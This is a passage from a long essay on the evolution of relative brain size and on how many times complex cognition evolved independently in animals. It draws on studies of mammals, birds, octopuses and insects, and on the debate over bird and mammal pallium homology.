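Nobody knows why the curve exists. The University of Reading's *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolution trend* calls it a "curious ceiling" and leaves open whether very large brains are too great a burden on the body. Venditti and colleagues looked for signs of this by adding the resting metabolic rates of 572 species to their model, but the curve remained. Baker and colleagues found the same curve in 4,679 species, from bees to whales, and traced it to differences within species. In species with large bodies, the bigger individuals have only slightly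 bigger brains than the smaller ones. This explains the curve in one sense, but the pattern within species is still unexplained.

### Three orders with a trend

Venditti and colleagues then estimated how fast relative brain size had changed on every branch of the mammal family tree. A branch has a rate of 1 if relative brain size changed at the background pace, and a higher rate if it changed faster. They multiplied each branch's length in time by its rate, then added the results along the path from the common ancestor to each living species. The total, called the pathwise rate, measures how much relative brain size changed along that path, regardless of direction.

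Suppose two species have each been evolving for 100 million years since their common ancestor. One changed at the background pace throughout, so its total change is 100. The other changed at three times that pace for the last 40 million years, so its total is 60 + 120 = 180. If rapid change shrank brains as often as it enlarged them, species with high totals would include both very large and very small brains, and the total would not predict brain size. If species with high totals mostly have large brains, the rapid change must have been mostly towards larger brains.

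Across all mammals, high totals went with large brains, as the Marsh-Lartet rule would suggest. But when Venditti and colleagues let the relationship differ between orders, it held only in primates, carnivores and rodents. It was about twice as steep in primates as in rodents, and nearly as steep in carnivores as in primates. The remaining mammals didn't show it even when pooled together, so the apparent rule for all mammals came from these three orders.

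The three orders contain 773 of the 1,504 species in the data, slightly more than half. However, the largest share of those 773 are rodents, which show the weakest trend.

The primate trend lasted more than 55 million years. Brain mass increased on over 80% of primate branches and body mass on fewer than 65%, so on at least 15% of branches the brain grew while the body did not. Shrinking bodies therefore can't be the main reason primates have large brains for their size. However, this count is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks, because Venditti and colleagues estimated the ancestors' brain masses with a model that already included the trend. The count mostly illustrates a result they had reached by other means.

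On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate. This is extreme, but the rate was also about 21 times the background on the branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, and about 16 times on the one leading to elephants, where it was sustained over 40 million years. A high rate can also mean that relative brain size shrank rapidly. The human figure is therefore good evidence that something unusual happened to human ancestors, but we can infer little about intelligence from an unusual rate alone.

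The method would also miss a slow increase in relative brain size that happened at the same pace in every lineage of an order, because all their totals would be about equal and there would be nothing to correlate with brain size. An early rise in the common ancestor of an order would also be hard to detect, because it adds the same amount to every descendant's total. The results for the other orders are therefore evidence against repeated bursts of increase, but they don't rule out a slow or early rise.

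Later work has tested the curve more than the trend. Baker and colleagues support the curve but did not repeat the test for trends. An influential 1999 analysis found no sign that primate brains lag behind when bodies grow, and Venditti and colleagues cite it in arguing that the curve makes such lags unnecessary. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) reanalysed the 31 pairs of living primates from that analysis with newer dates and a different statistical method, and did find a lag. In pairs that had separated long ago, brains had caught up and then exceeded the size expected for the body.

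Dunbar uses separate lines for different groups, and if Dunbar is right, a single curve may be too simple for primates. Still, pressure toward larger brains in primates would produce roughly this kind of overshoot. The support is modest, because there are only 31 pairs and the results depend on the statistical method.

### When the body does the changing

Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, tried to find out whether each change in relative brain size came from a change in the brain or in the body. In a family tree of 1,311 living and 107 extinct mammal species, they found 29 points where the relationship between brain size and body size had changed, resulting in 30 distinct relationships.

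Many of these changes were due more to body size than to brain size. Seals and sea lions evolved a much wider range of body sizes than other carnivores after they moved partly into the sea, while their brains varied less. A large seal therefore has a small brain for its weight, although selection may never have favoured a smaller brain. Great apes and the group containing baboons and macaques also changed mainly in body size. In the human line, by contrast, brain size varied 6.45 times as much as in great apes, and body size only 1.58 times as much.

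Birds show a similar mixture. Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, studied more than 2,000 living and extinct birds, along with 12 dinosaurs from the group that gave rise to birds. After the mass extinction 66 million years ago, several groups of birds gained relative brain size because their bodies shrank. Parrots and crows, which have the largest brains for their size of any birds, got there by different routes:

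| Group | Body | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants | Grew enormously | Grew even more than the body would predict |
| Early toothed whales | Shrank | Shrank less |
| Dolphins | Shrank further | Grew |
| Human line, compared with great apes | Changed little or shrank | Grew |
| Parrots | Shrank | Changed less than the body |
| Crows | Grew | Grew faster than the body |

Smaers and colleagues note that the history of the early toothed whales depends on how one reads an uncertain fossil record.

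I think parrots and early toothed whales should stay on the list of animals in which selection favoured a large brain. Brains use a lot of energy, and a smaller body has less food to spare for the brain.

If a parrot's ancestors had no use for such a large brain, selection should have shrunk it along with the body. So if the brain stayed large while the body shrank, selection may have kept it large. It may also be the kind of lag Dunbar describes, in which the body changed quickly and the brain had not yet caught up. We can't tell which explanation is right from relative brain size alone.

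Some of the changes that Smaers and colleagues found may also come from fitting straight lines to a curve. They report that small-brained groups such as bats, shrews and their relatives, marsupials and many rodents moved to a steeper line with a lower starting point. These are mostly small animals, and a straight line fitted to the small end of a flattening curve would be steeper and start lower even if the relationship between brain and body size had not changed. Great apes and seals, which are large, have the shallowest lines, as the curve would also predict. The human line does not fit this explanation because it is the steepest of all. Venditti and colleagues report comparing their curve with a model that has one line per order, not with the 30 relationships of Smaers and colleagues, so the disagreement remains open.

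Even a correct measure of relative brain size can mislead about ability. A polar bear and a California sea lion have similar body masses, but the bear's brain is twice as large. According to Smaers and colleagues, the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions associated with higher cognition, relative to regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions. Measuring size alone can also miss changes in the brain over evolutionary time. *Novel neuroanatomical integration and scaling define avian brain shape evolution and development* (Watanabe, Balanoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 37 living or recently extinct birds with six dinosaurs. Between birds' closest dinosaur relatives and modern birds, the cerebrum, the large front part of the brain, changed considerably in shape but little in size.

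### Bodies before brains

The studies so far rely mostly on living species to infer what ancestors were like. Fossils provide more direct evidence, and they contradict the idea of a steady rise in brain size.

*Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) uses skull scans of mammals that lived before and after the asteroid strike. Of its 34 new scans, 17 are from the Paleocene, the first 10 million years after the extinction, from which good skulls are very rare. Mammals' brains got larger during this period, but their body size increased faster, so relative brain size fell below its level in the age of dinosaurs. This happened independently in several groups.

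Relative brain size then rose in the Eocene, which began 56 million years ago. It rose separately in early primates, rodents, carnivores and both main groups of hoofed mammals. Most of the growth was in the neocortex, which combines information from the senses, and in a region that helps control eye movements. The part of the brain that handles smell did not show this growth. Predators and omnivores had relative brain sizes no larger than those of plant-eaters in the Paleocene, but larger ones in the Eocene. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that a larger body was useful at first, when the survivors of the extinction had empty habitats to fill, and that larger brains became worthwhile as those habitats filled up and competition increased.

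The order of events fits this explanation, but it could fit others too. It does count against Frank Drake's idea that mass extinctions favour intelligence, because the mammals that flourished for 10 million years after this extinction had smaller brains relative to their body size than the mammals before it.

The fossils also show an early rise in relative brain size in hoofed mammals, where Venditti and colleagues found no trend. Both results could be right, because the pathwise method would have trouble detecting a rise near the base of a group, and relative brain size may have stopped rising afterwards.

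The extinction of small-brained lineages also raises a group's average EQ, even if no surviving lineage changes. Many of the small-brained groups that had done well in the Paleocene later died out, while the larger-brained groups survived. Suppose half the lineages have an EQ of 0.6 and half have an EQ of 1.0, for an average of 0.8. If four-fifths of the small-brained lineages die out and none of the others do, the average rises to 0.93.

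Small-brained mammals also seem to have been more vulnerable to extinction in more recent times. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, found this pattern in extinctions between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. If it is common, large brains have an advantage that a count of increases and decreases within lineages would miss. But humans were spreading across the world for much of that time, so the pattern may not hold for earlier extinctions. The small-brained groups of the Paleocene also differed from their successors in many other ways, any of which might have caused their extinction.

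### Lineages whose brains shrank

Bats are the best-known case of a group in which some brains shrank. In *Bigger is not always better*, Safi, Seid and Dechmann (2005) compared brain size, body mass and wing area in 104 species. Relative to the ancestral state, brains had shrunk in bats that fly fast and grown in bats that manoeuvre through complex habitats such as dense vegetation. Safi and colleagues concluded that reduction and enlargement are equally important. The changes do not seem to have been very rapid, since Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain size in bats generally evolved about 2.5 times more slowly than the mammalian background rate. They suggest that flight may have constrained its evolution.

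Migration may have had a similar effect in songbirds and their relatives. *Evolutionary Divergence in Brain Size between Migratory and Resident Birds* (Sol, Garcia and colleagues, 2010) found that, in a sample of 600 species, migratory birds had smaller brains for their size than year-round residents. Small-brained birds might have started to migrate because they coped badly with winter, or migration might have come first and then favoured smaller brains. Sol and colleagues reconstructed the order of events on the family tree and found much more support for the second explanation. The ancestors were probably large-brained residents, and once a lineage had become migratory, its brain was more likely to shrink than to grow.

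They suggest that learning about a place is less useful to a bird that soon leaves it. But migratory distance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in relative brain size, and the difference was not significant in the crow family. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, found no clear effect of migration across 1,886 bird species after controlling for other factors, although they did find one in some groups. So migration probably shrank brains in certain lineages but not in birds generally.

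Ksepka and colleagues add the moa, the extinct giant birds of New Zealand, whose relative brain size fell markedly. Island life may also have shrunk the brain of a human relative. Zimmer (2005), in *Look! Up in the Sky! Flying Hobbits!*, discussed the bat findings alongside the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about three feet tall from the Indonesian island of Flores. Its brain shrank a lot if it descended from a larger-brained species such as *Homo erectus*, but may have shrunk little or not at all if its ancestors were already small-brained. Island birds, by contrast, tend to have larger brains than their mainland relatives, so island life has no single effect on brain size.

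### No common cause in birds

If selection favoured larger brains in many lineages for the same reason, large brains should be associated with the same circumstances in each of them. Hardie and Cooney tested this in birds by comparing relative brain size with diet, foraging method, migration, social life and how fast chicks develop.

The clearest pattern across all birds was that species whose chicks hatch well developed have smaller brains than those whose chicks hatch helpless. Birds that pick food from leaves and bark also had larger brains than birds that catch insects in flight, and Hardie and Cooney suspect that picking food requires finer control of movement. Species that defend territories all year had somewhat larger brains too. But none of these factors explained more than about 1.3% of the variation. Highly social birds did not have larger brains than solitary ones, which goes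 against the idea that social rivalry drives brain growth, although the measure of social life mostly reflected how faithful mates are to each other.

When Hardie and Cooney analysed 13 groups of birds separately, different factors were linked to brain size in different groups, and in three groups none were. Small samples and the limited variety of lifestyles within each group may partly explain these results. The study also compares living species rather than measuring change over time. Still, it offers little support for a single general pressure towards larger brains.

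### Driven in some groups, but not in most

McShea's three tests give different results for different groups. The simplest is whether the minimum has risen, and mammals pass it only weakly, if at all. *Digitized endocasts and brains*, which examines 172 fossil and living specimens, finds that only a few extinct mammals had brains below the range of living ones. The minimum has therefore risen only slightly, and the extinction of small-brained groups could account for that.

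Testing subgroups far above the lower limit on relative brain size is more informative. Primates already had relatively large brains in the Eocene, well above any such limit, so the strong upward trend among them looks driven. The trend in carnivores probably is too, for the same reason, but the evidence for rodents is weaker.

The comparisons of ancestors with descendants rely mostly on reconstructed ancestors. This limited evidence suggests that brain size tended to increase in primates and decrease in migratory songbirds, and that it changed in both directions in bats.

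These results rule out the strongest version of the claim that selection favours intelligence. If larger brains were generally better, relative brain size should have risen in most orders. The results do support the weaker claim that selection has favoured larger brains in some orders. In at least one order, and probably three, something pushed relative brain size up for tens of millions of years, and selection is the obvious candidate.

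Chance is a poor explanation of large human brains, although all the orders without a trend could be cited as evidence that intelligence spread by chance. Human ancestors belonged to an order whose brains were already getting larger, so they were not simply at the far end of a random walk with no upward bias. The primate trend also weakens the view that human brains came from a single accident, though the exceptional speed of change on the human branch leaves room for one late in human evolution.

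The primate trend deserves somewhat less weight, for the reason Lineweaver gave about elephants and their trunks. Carnivores and rodents are better evidence because humans belong to neither order, and they suggest that sustained increases do happen. Neither order has produced a technological species, however, so a long upward trend in relative brain size is evidently not enough to produce one.

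## How many times complex cognition evolved

Brain size is only a proxy for intelligence, so we can't count the lineages that became clever by counting those whose brains grew. Tests of living animals give better evidence, provided researchers can work out which abilities evolved separately. Here, complex cognition means solving problems in ways that inborn responses and simple conditioning don't obviously explain, such as picking up a tool today to use tomorrow. It requires more than flexible learning, but an animal could have it in one area of life without general intelligence.

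Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, conclude that intelligence evolved independently in several major groups of animals. They cite at least ten origins for image-forming vision but give no number for intelligence. Giving one would seem to require first deciding what counts as intelligence and as an origin.

### The candidates

Eight groups come up most often. The dates in the table are approximate, and the older ones are less certain.

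| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor probably had |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes | 6 to 7 million years ago (chimpanzees), about 15 million (orangutans) | The brain of an ape |
| Capuchin monkeys | About 40 million | The brain of a small primate |
| Toothed whales | About 90 million | A small brain with a neocortex |
| Elephants | About 100 million | A small brain with a neocortex |
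| Crows | About 320 million | A simple forebrain, perhaps like a lizard's |
| Parrots | About 320 million | The same |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | More than 500 million | Nerve cells, and at most a very simple brain |
| Social insects | More than 500 million | The same |

The evidence for complex cognition in great apes is strong, but it is nearly useless for counting how many times such cognition evolved, because apes are so closely related to us. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to get food out of a device with a tool. They then blocked the device, let the apes choose among suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent them to another room. The apes often took a suitable tool with them and brought it back an hour later, and in some tests the next morning. The main doubt is whether the apes were planning or had simply come to like objects that had brought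 them food. Mulcahy and Call ran a control to test the second explanation, but on only a few animals.

Capuchins are a better test of repeated evolution, because most monkeys don't use stone tools. Elisabetta Visalberghi and colleagues (2009) offered wild capuchins in Brazil a choice of stones for cracking nuts, including artificial ones whose size was misleading about their weight. The monkeys reliably chose the heavier stone, even when it was smaller. This shows that they judge stones by weight, which is what matters for cracking nuts. But this is a single skill, and it built on the grasping hands and primate brain they had inherited.

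In the 1980s, Louis Herman and colleagues taught artificial languages to two bottlenose dolphins, using gestures with one and sounds with the other. Word order mattered, so "take the hoop to the ball" and "take the ball to the hoop" were different commands. Both dolphins carried out many commands that were new to them. But these were two captive animals with years of training, and they may have learned which position in a command stood for which role without understanding anything like grammar.

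Other evidence about whales and dolphins is less direct. A letter in Inference describes a survey in which species with tight-knit social groups had the largest brains and the widest range of behaviour, including group hunting and complex calls. This correlation doesn't show what caused what. Brain size also proves little about their cognition, since large bodies need large brains.

Elephants have had fewer controlled tests than any other mammal on the list. In one of the best, Joshua Plotnik and colleagues (2011) threaded a rope around a table of food so that two elephants had to pull the two ends at the same time. If one pulled alone, the rope slid out. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner, and mostly didn't pull when the partner couldn't reach the other end. They may have understood that they needed help, or they may have learned a rule such as "pull when another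 elephant is beside me".

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) gave ravens a task much like the one for apes. The ravens chose a tool they would need 15 minutes later, or 17 hours later in another test, over useless objects. But Johan Lind (2018) built a computer model that learned only by association, with no ability to think ahead, and it could reproduce this kind of result. The model also applied to the apes' results, so it gives no reason to rank apes above ravens, though it may weaken the evidence that either can plan ahead.

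In a study of parrots, Alice Auersperg and colleagues (2013) put a nut behind five different locks, each blocking the next. One Goffin's cockatoo opened them all without help in under two hours, and several others succeeded after watching a skilled bird or being given the locks one at a time. When the experimenters removed a lock or changed the order, the birds mostly went straight to the first lock they still needed to open. This is hard to explain as a memorised sequence, though a bird that simply tried whatever was visibly in the way might also do fairly well.

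Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) tested self-control in six cuttlefish, which are close relatives of octopuses. Each could eat a piece of prawn immediately or wait for a live shrimp, which it preferred. They waited between 50 and 130 seconds, but did not wait when the shrimp was visible but never became available. The cuttlefish that waited longest were the quickest to adjust when a learned rule was reversed. However, the sample was small, and the ability to wait is quite different from the ability to reason.

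Social insects are the disputed case. Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017) trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had glued down the nearer ones. When the watchers were tested with all the balls loose, they usually improved on what they had seen by moving the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour. On a sceptical reading, watching drew their attention to the balls and the target, and ordinary learning explains the rest of their behaviour. Some people doubt that a bee could be doing anything more, because it has fewer than a million neurons. That doubt is a reason to examine the experiment closely, but using it as evidence about what small brains can do would be circular.

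Similar doubts have come up about nearly all of these animals. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, describe the standard question as whether simple, "low-level" explanations are enough or whether "cognition" is involved. If association explains all of these results, the animals are still unusual, since most species have shown nothing similar. But the trait that evolved repeatedly would then be very good learning, which is less demanding than planning or reasoning. The next section covers whether any of these abilities are general.

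### What makes two origins separate

Suppose eight groups of animals descend from one ancestor through three rounds of splitting, and only two of the groups, on opposite sides of the first split, can plan ahead. Two separate gains would explain this. If the common ancestor could already plan, the explanation needs the original gain and at least four losses, making five changes instead of two. This is roughly why biologists think crows and apes became clever separately. Most of the birds and mammals between them on the family tree show much less sign of these abilities, which would take a great many losses to explain if the common ancestor already had them.

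This reasoning assumes that gains are not extremely rare compared with losses. Someone who believes that complex cognition is almost impossible to evolve has a reason to prefer one gain and many losses, and will count fewer origins. The count is therefore not a completely neutral test of how easily intelligence evolves, because it depends a little on what one already assumes about that. I don't think this matters much for crows and apes, where a single origin would require so many losses, but it matters more for close relatives.

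Crows and parrots, for example, belong to neighbouring branches of the bird family tree that probably separated around 60 million years ago. If their common ancestor was already clever, they count as one origin of complex cognition. But they evolved large brains relative to their bodies in different ways, as parrots' bodies shrank while crows' bodies and brains both grew. This suggests that at least some of the gain was separate. Apes and capuchins raise the same problem, but the case for counting them separately is weaker because their common ancestor was more recent.

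Lineweaver's difficulty also applies here, because separate lineages may build the same trait from the same inherited parts. The philosopher Rachell Powell discusses this problem in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), where she asks what explains the repetition. Sometimes the inherited parts explain it. For example, many populations of stickleback fish have lost their pelvic spines after moving into lakes, repeatedly through changes to the same genetic switch. This is good evidence about what sticklebacks can easily evolve, but a poor guide to what animals without the switch will evolve.

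In other cases the shared parts are too generic to explain the result. Squid and vertebrates both have camera eyes, and both use the gene *Pax6* to build them. But insects use a version of the same gene to build compound eyes, which have a very different design, so the gene can't explain why squid and vertebrates both evolved camera eyes. Conway Morris has a better explanation, which is that there are few good ways to focus an image. This kind of repetition could be expected in unrelated life too.

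For Powell, the more specific inherited machinery is to a trait, the more it counts against the trait having evolved independently. I think this is the right test, and better than asking whether two lineages share any genes, since all animals do. But it is hard to apply to brains. Neurons are clearly generic, because jellyfish have them. A six-layered neocortex is much more specific, but mice have one too, so even that doesn't guarantee anything like a chimpanzee's intelligence.

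Powell also warns against counting whole animals when only some of their traits are repeatable, which she calls the "bundling fallacy" in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. Science fiction, for example, gives aliens an octopus's body and a humanlike mind, as though the two had to occur together. Complex cognition also combines separate traits, such as memory for places, self-control, tool use and learning from others. Each could have evolved a different number of times, and an animal that does well at one may never have been tested on the rest.

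Osvath, who worked on the raven experiment, and his colleagues add that when similar abilities evolve separately, the constraints an animal starts with may matter as much as selection. If so, complex cognition might have evolved several times among vertebrates partly because vertebrate brains readily evolve in that direction.

### Birds and mammals

Biologists have studied this possibility most closely in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, much of the pallium forms the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds lack this sheet, and most of their pallium consists of clusters of neurons, many of them in a bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). For much of the twentieth century, anatomists took the lack of layers as a sign that birds lived mainly by reflex.

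Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts how this view broke down. In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in birds' brains and found that circuits in the DVR resembled those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. A few decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium, which suggested that they had evolved separately. For years, neither side had a way to settle the disagreement.

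Three papers in Science in February 2025 tried to combine the two approaches. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied how the circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. In all three animals, one group of neurons receives information from the senses, another combines it with other information, and a third sends the result to the rest of the brain. To find out when each group forms, the researchers injected chick embryos at different points in development with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and later checked where the marked cells had ended up.

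The circuit's neurons form in a different order in chicks and mice. The receiving neurons are among the first to form in the chick's DVR, but in the mouse's neocortex other neurons form before them. The last to form in the mouse are neurons that combine information, while the last to form in the chick are not part of the circuit. Where the neurons form also differs, as Puelles had found. In mammals a single type of stem cell can produce every kind of neuron in the circuit, whereas birds need at least two types, in different places. In geckos, the upper circuit forms in the same order as a mammal's, and the lower one forms in the same order as a bird's DVR.

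Inhibitory neurons, which damp down activity, were very similar in chicks and mice, but excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, mostly were not. The one clear match among excitatory neurons was between those in the mesopallium, part of the bird pallium, and some in the deep and outer-side parts of the mammalian cortex.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues compared cell types instead in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024; final version in *Science*). They measured which genes were active in about 92,000 cells from the pallium of adult chickens and looked for matches in mice and lizards. Almost every type of inhibitory neuron had a counterpart in the mouse, as did many excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. Most excitatory neurons elsewhere had changed a great deal. The neurons that receive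 sensory information in the DVR looked more like mouse neurons that handle smell than like the receiving layer of the neocortex, which they should match on Karten's view.

Two regions of the bird's brain, the hyperpallium at the top and the nidopallium in the DVR, develop from different parts of the embryo, and their cells are still mostly distinct a day or two before hatching. In adults, many of the cells are so alike that Zaremba and colleagues found no reliable difference in which stretches of their DNA were open for use. Cells with different origins can therefore become nearly identical within one animal. This weakens any argument that two species must have inherited a type of neuron from a common ancestor because their adult neurons look alike.

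The remaining paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025), by Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues, found more similarity between birds and mammals. They studied enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in a cell, and compared species using neural networks trained to recognise the enhancer patterns of each cell type. The patterns for inhibitory neurons and supporting cells were very similar in birds and mammals. Those for excitatory neurons ranged from similar to quite different, with the mesopallium again matching the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. In an early version of the work, a piece of chicken DNA from a mesopallial cell type switched on a marker gene in the deep layers of the mouse cortex, though only faintly.

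In all three papers, then, inhibitory neurons are old and shared, and the mesopallium has something in common with deep cortex. Their interpretations of the rest differ. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that circuits descended from the same ancestral circuit should still develop in the same way. On this assumption, their results are strong evidence of separate evolution. But development can change while the finished structure stays the same, so a defender of Karten's view could accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion. The gecko's upper circuit, which forms in the mammalian order, is also consistent with the common ancestor having had a simple version of the cortical circuit.

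They also make a mathematical argument for convergence. They simulated growing networks, adding neurons in the order seen in each animal. The real orders in both chicks and mice scored higher on a measure of network structure than rearranged ones, which suggests that both were adapting to similar demands. I give this argument little weight, because the model treats the early connections as mostly random and nobody has shown that the measure matters to an animal.

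Outside experts disagreed about whose view the papers supported. According to Quanta Magazine, the neurobiologist Maria Tosches thought they supported Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked with Karten, thought they fitted Karten's view better. The dispute has continued since. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) emphasises how many cell types vertebrates have kept despite the different layouts of their forebrains. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) notes that biologists still disagree about how many basic divisions the pallium has and which ones correspond between species.

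The dispute matters less for counting origins of intelligence than the headlines suggested. The experiments used chickens, mice and lizards, none of which is on the list of candidates. All birds and lizards have a DVR, so it evolved long before crows and parrots became unusually clever. Even if Karten were entirely right, the common ancestor of birds and mammals 320 million years ago would have had the circuits without the intelligence, and crows and apes would still have become clever separately. The papers are relevant to how much the two lineages had in common at the start. On the evidence so far, they shared a set of inhibitory neurons, a hippocampus and perhaps a rough version of some excitatory circuits, and each evolved most of the rest independently. By Powell's test, that makes birds and mammals two largely independent origins, though less independent of each other than either is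 of the octopus.

### Octopuses

*Cephalopod Brains* (Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) compares the brains of octopuses and vertebrates, which have evolved separately for more than 500 million years. An octopus's brain surrounds its gullet and has more than 30 lobes, formed from fused clusters of nerve cells that other molluscs also have. Bains and Schulze-Makuch note that about two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in the nerve cords of its arms.

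The vertical lobe, at the top of the octopus brain, has over 25 million nerve cells. Together with a neighbouring lobe, it forms the largest centre for learning and memory known in any invertebrate. Researchers have long compared it to parts of the mammalian brain involved in memory. They are similar in function and, to some extent, in wiring, but as far as anyone can tell, octopuses and mammals did not inherit these structures from their common ancestor.

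Most of what octopuses and vertebrates share is also found in other animals. Both use *Pax6* and related genes to lay out the nervous system along the body, and Shigeno and colleagues report that many invertebrates have the same basic set of genes for building neurons. Octopuses have added to this set, for example with unusually many genes for protocadherins, which are proteins that help neurons connect. Vertebrates expanded the same gene family separately. Octopuses also edit the RNA copied from their genes to an exceptional degree, which lets one gene produce several versions of a protein.

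Some biologists have suggested instead that the distant ancestor already had a fairly complex brain centre, which most of its descendants lost. That would explain why the higher brain centres of insects, some worms and vertebrates share certain features, but it would require losses in a great many simpler animals. Even if it were true, most of what makes an octopus unusual must have evolved more recently, because clams and snails are much more closely related to octopuses than we are and have nothing comparable to the octopus's large vertical lobe.

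The separate origin of octopus brains is about as well established as anything in this field, but the evidence for octopuses' intelligence is weaker than their reputation suggests. Octopuses open jars, escape from tanks and carry shells for shelter, but many of their best-known feats come from anecdotes or small studies. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, cite octopuses, dolphins and birds as examples of very different brains producing similar minds. Experiments support a fairly detailed comparison between birds and apes, but for octopuses they support a comparison only in learning, memory and self-control. It is too early to say much about octopus planning or reasoning.

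Coombs and Trestman would add arthropods, the group that includes insects. They propose that vertebrates, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and arthropods separately evolved complex brains and cognition, each time alongside a small set of traits for steering the body through three-dimensional space by sight. If they are right, this shared pattern would be better evidence that selection favours complex cognition than the number of origins alone. But several commentators disputed both the premise and the conclusion, and three cases are too few to rule out coincidence.

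### Old parts in new mammals

Apes, whales and elephants certainly inherited the same basic mammalian brain, but it is less clear whether they became clever by changing the same parts of it. In *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals*, Smaers, Turner and colleagues (2018) looked at the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to make movements smooth and automatic. Its outer parts, the lateral hemispheres, are new in mammals and work closely with the regions of the cortex that combine information. These hemispheres may help to make sequences of thought smooth and automatic, as the rest of the cerebellum does for sequences of movement.

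The lateral parts of the cerebellum, relative to the middle, were 2.3 to 4.4 times as large as expected in apes, toothed whales, and seals and sea lions. They were 0.6 to 0.7 times the expected size in cats and their relatives, and only 0.2 to 0.3 times in even-toed hoofed mammals. Whales descend from even-toed hoofed mammals, so the relative size of their lateral parts seems to have gone from well below average to among the highest. Elephants also tended to have large lateral parts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

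Smaers and colleagues also found that primate species with relatively large lateral parts did better on a combined measure from nine cognitive tasks, while the size of the whole cerebellum made no clear difference. They could not check this in other mammals because no other order has comparable test results. As indirect support, they point out that several of the mammals with large lateral parts, including dolphins and seals, can learn to imitate new sounds.

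Seals are rarely listed among the most intelligent animals, yet by this measure they belong with apes and dolphins. Researchers may have underrated them, which would add another lineage to the count. Or large lateral hemispheres may be mainly useful for something else, such as controlling complicated movements or sounds, and track performance on cognitive tests only in primates. The present data can't distinguish between these explanations.

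The study also uses "parallel" and "convergent" differently from Powell. It calls the change in apes and seals parallel because both began from a similar state, and the change in whales convergent because they began from a different one. Powell's distinction depends on whether the same inherited machinery produced the change, and it probably did in all three groups. If the lateral hemispheres of the cerebellum are part of the reason these animals are clever, then mammals already had a structure that selection could enlarge whenever it was useful, and it did so in several lineages. That makes repeated evolution within mammals easier to understand, but less informative about animals without those hemispheres, including birds.

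### Between two and eight

On a loose definition, a lineage counts if its members have passed a reasonably controlled test of complex cognition in at least one area and probably gained the ability after splitting from the other candidates. All eight groups in the table might qualify, with humans included among the great apes. The total falls to seven without social insects, to six if capuchins and apes are also counted as one origin, and to five if crows and parrots are as well. Five to eight is therefore a defensible range, but it could well be an underestimate, because most animals remain untested, and bees and ants may deserve to be counted separately if insects count at all.

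A strict definition counts an origin only if the lineage also evolved most of the relevant brain structures independently. Apes, capuchins, whales and elephants then count as a single mammalian origin, and crows and parrots as a single avian one. If birds and mammals inherited their circuits from a common ancestor, they merge too, leaving only vertebrates and cephalopods. If they are counted separately and insects are included, there are four origins. The strict range is therefore two to four, and three (mammals, birds and cephalopods) seems the most reasonable figure. Even this depends on how demanding the behavioural standard is, because the evidence for including cephalopods is weaker on behaviour than on anatomy.

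Each count includes the origin in our own lineage, which we would have observed however unlikely it was. Excluding it leaves four to seven origins under the loose definition and one to three under the strict one. Bains and Schulze-Makuch take such repetition to mean that intelligence can evolve by many routes and, given time, will do so fairly reliably. The claim about many routes is well supported, since crows, dolphins and octopuses plainly took different ones. How reliably intelligence evolves also depends on how many lineages had the opportunity, which nobody knows.

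Technological intelligence has evolved only once under either definition. Other human species, such as *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, made tools and in some cases probably controlled fire, but they inherited much of that ability from the same ancestors as we did. None of the other lineages in the table has produced a technological species.

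## Are animal minds general, or collections of special skills?

Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and lives on them through the winter. Deborah Olson, Alan Kamil and colleagues (1995) compared it with three other seed-hiding species on two memory tests. The nutcrackers did best when the birds had to remember a location, but not when they had to remember a colour. Nutcrackers apparently evolved a better memory for places without evolving a better memory for everything else.

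If a dozen lineages evolved that kind of memory, it would show that selection often favours remembering where food is, but not that it favours general intelligence. The same is true of navigation in ants or pigeons. So the five to eight origins of complex cognition count as origins of general intelligence only if each animal's different abilities come from the same mental machinery, which is much harder to test than any single ability.

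### What a g factor measures

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with the g factor, a statistical factor that captures how far performance on different tests rises and falls together. Here are some invented scores for five monkeys of one species:

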